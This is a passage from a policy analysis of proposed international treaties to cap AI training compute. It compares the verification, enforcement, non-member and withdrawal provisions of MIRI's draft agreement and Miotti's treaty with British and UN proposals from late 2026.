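OpenAI had closer ties to the researchers. Baker's report for the company's policy research team appeared a month before the founders' statement. The founders thanked Miles Brundage, who later worked with Baker on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their remark about tracking compute suggests that they knew of the researchers' work, but they cited no research. OpenAI was evidently interested in verification before it had Baker's results.

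Elsewhere, citations give firmer evidence that this research was used. Llerena's *Global Governance of High Risk AI* (2024), an early legal proposal, cites Shavit's paper. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Sastry and colleagues and examines how controlling compute could help put such institutions into practice. To explain why most proposed treaties set their thresholds in FLOP, Scholefield and colleagues also use the argument by Sastry and colleagues that compute is easy to detect, withhold and measure.

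The clearest case is MIRI's draft agreement. Its first author, Scher, had written *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Lisa Thiergart a year earlier, in November 2024. The agreement cites that report, along with 2025 studies by Baker's group and the University of Oxford, for its central claim that states can locate chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It cites CNAS and RAND on the need for physical access to chips. The agreement's bandwidth limits, permanent cameras and re-runs of declared work also appear in Scher and Thiergart's report. The agreement doesn't cite Shavit's paper, Sastry's paper or Baker's 2023 study, so their ideas probably reached it through the later work.

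MIRI did not get the idea of a cap from this research. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, had called for one in March 2023. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said a main motive for the treaty was the forthcoming book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of Congress and others had also been asking for concrete proposals.

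In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted to shut down every large cluster, while the 2025 agreement would let data centres keep running existing models under supervision. The drafters explain that a ban on dangerous training needs either a world without AI chips or a way of checking what the chips do, and they choose checking. That choice depends on the verification research. It makes the proposal much easier for governments to accept, but also more fragile, because a state that decides to break the rules would still have the chips.

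### What happens after inspectors find a violation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties, and the IAEA can only refer a case to the United Nations. North Korea had already left the treaty when it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions anyway, but North Korea kept its weapons.

Miotti relies on the same route. States would report suspected violations by any "individual or group" to the Security Council. That phrase fits a company better than a government. States would settle disputes with one another by negotiation. The United States and China, the two countries most able to break the cap, could each veto Council action against themselves.

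Under MIRI's draft, a state that suspects another of a violation would notify it and the Executive Council. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

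The drafters chose short deadlines because AI moves quickly, but training can be faster than those deadlines. In five days, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would perform about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the cap of 10²⁴, so other states might still stop it in time. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would pass the cap in 28 hours. If the owner of a site with the computing power of 1.4 million H100s defied the inspectors and reconnected its chips, the site could pass the cap in about 40 minutes, even at 30% of rated speed.

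In an emergency, a single state could use force without waiting for the Council. It would need credible evidence that someone was building or about to build superintelligence, and under the agreement any unauthorised training above the cap would be presumed to have this aim. The state would have to publish its reasons, try to spare civilians and stop once the danger had passed. The Council would review the action afterwards. Since its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

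Members would also promise not to treat these attacks as provocations or retaliate for them. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed one of its data centres. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it is less believable between the United States and China. In a prisoner's dilemma, a threat that a state does not believe adds almost nothing to the loss it expects from cheating, so it would do little to restrain that state.

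The drafters defend the clause by arguing that deterrence is central to their agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. They add that written conditions may help prevent abuse, since states already attack one another's weapons programmes without such conditions. Their examples include Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

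The strikes on Iran are an awkward precedent, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Attacking a data centre might have a similar effect. It would destroy the chips, but copies of the model's weights could already be elsewhere, and the attacked state would have strong reason to expel the inspectors who might look for them.

The commentary also describes ways to stop a violation without an attack. Both powers could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries. Both options would need secure chips that manufacturers do not yet make. A third option is to keep important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them. The drafters left all three out of the main text in favour of what they call minimal deterrence.

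### States that do not sign, and states that leave

A cap that binds only its members might not last long. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Firms in countries considering membership would also worry about competitors outside the cap.

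Miotti's treaty has no clause about countries that don't join. It would come into force with two members, and nothing in it would stop them from selling chips to everyone else. Miotti cites a work by Robert Trager and colleagues that does address this. As Scholefield and colleagues explain it, an international organisation would certify each country's AI rules, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

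MIRI's agreement would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, though they could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor the machines. This gives a country that wants its own AI industry a strong reason to join. The incentive would be weaker for a country that had already bought its chips, and the restriction only works while there are few suppliers, as there are now. Article XII would also apply to outsiders, but a country that never signed has not agreed that other states may bomb its data centres. An attacker would have to rely on the general right of self-defence, and lawyers disagree about whether that right covers a danger that has not yet appeared.

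Joining would also have a political drawback. The American and Chinese members of the Executive Council could amend the agreement for everybody. Other states could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. In MIRI's alternative version, a conference with one vote per member fills ten of the Council's 15 seats. This would give middle-sized countries more reason to trust the Council, though the United States and China would have less reason to create it.

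Taiwan needs a separate solution because of its chip factories. The drafters suggest modeling it on Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. China's seat on the Executive Council would make a similar arrangement for chip factories more delicate.

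Members could also leave under Miotti's Article XIII, which lets a state withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties commonly contain such a clause, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Miotti's version has no provision for the departing state's chips, so that state could spend the six months preparing its data and software, then lawfully start a large run on the day its withdrawal took effect.

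MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that time the state would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and after leaving it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters found no precedent for such strict conditions, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program. A government determined to leave would probably keep its chips, and the other members would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

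The drafters acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign. An appendix to the 2025 agreement describes a gradual route, which they call hypothetical and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and research on verification. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centre locations, and warn each other before major training runs. This resembles Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system that can grow. In a note to the alternative version, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first because it thinks the situation is already out of hand.

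### What governments proposed in late 2026

Official proposals remain much closer to the first step on that route than to a cap. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but not a limit on training compute.

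A week earlier, Guterres had asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He, too, called for independent checks but did not propose a cap.

An independent check on a company, such as testing its models or reviewing its incident reports, needs the company's cooperation and a government willing to insist on it. Checking that a rival government has no secret training run requires registers of chips, access to data centres and a search for hidden sites, and neither proposal, as announced, includes them. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who predicted in 2024 that the near future would bring non-binding agreements and declarations of principle, which might prepare the way for treaties. The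 proposals of November 2026 fit the first part of that prediction.
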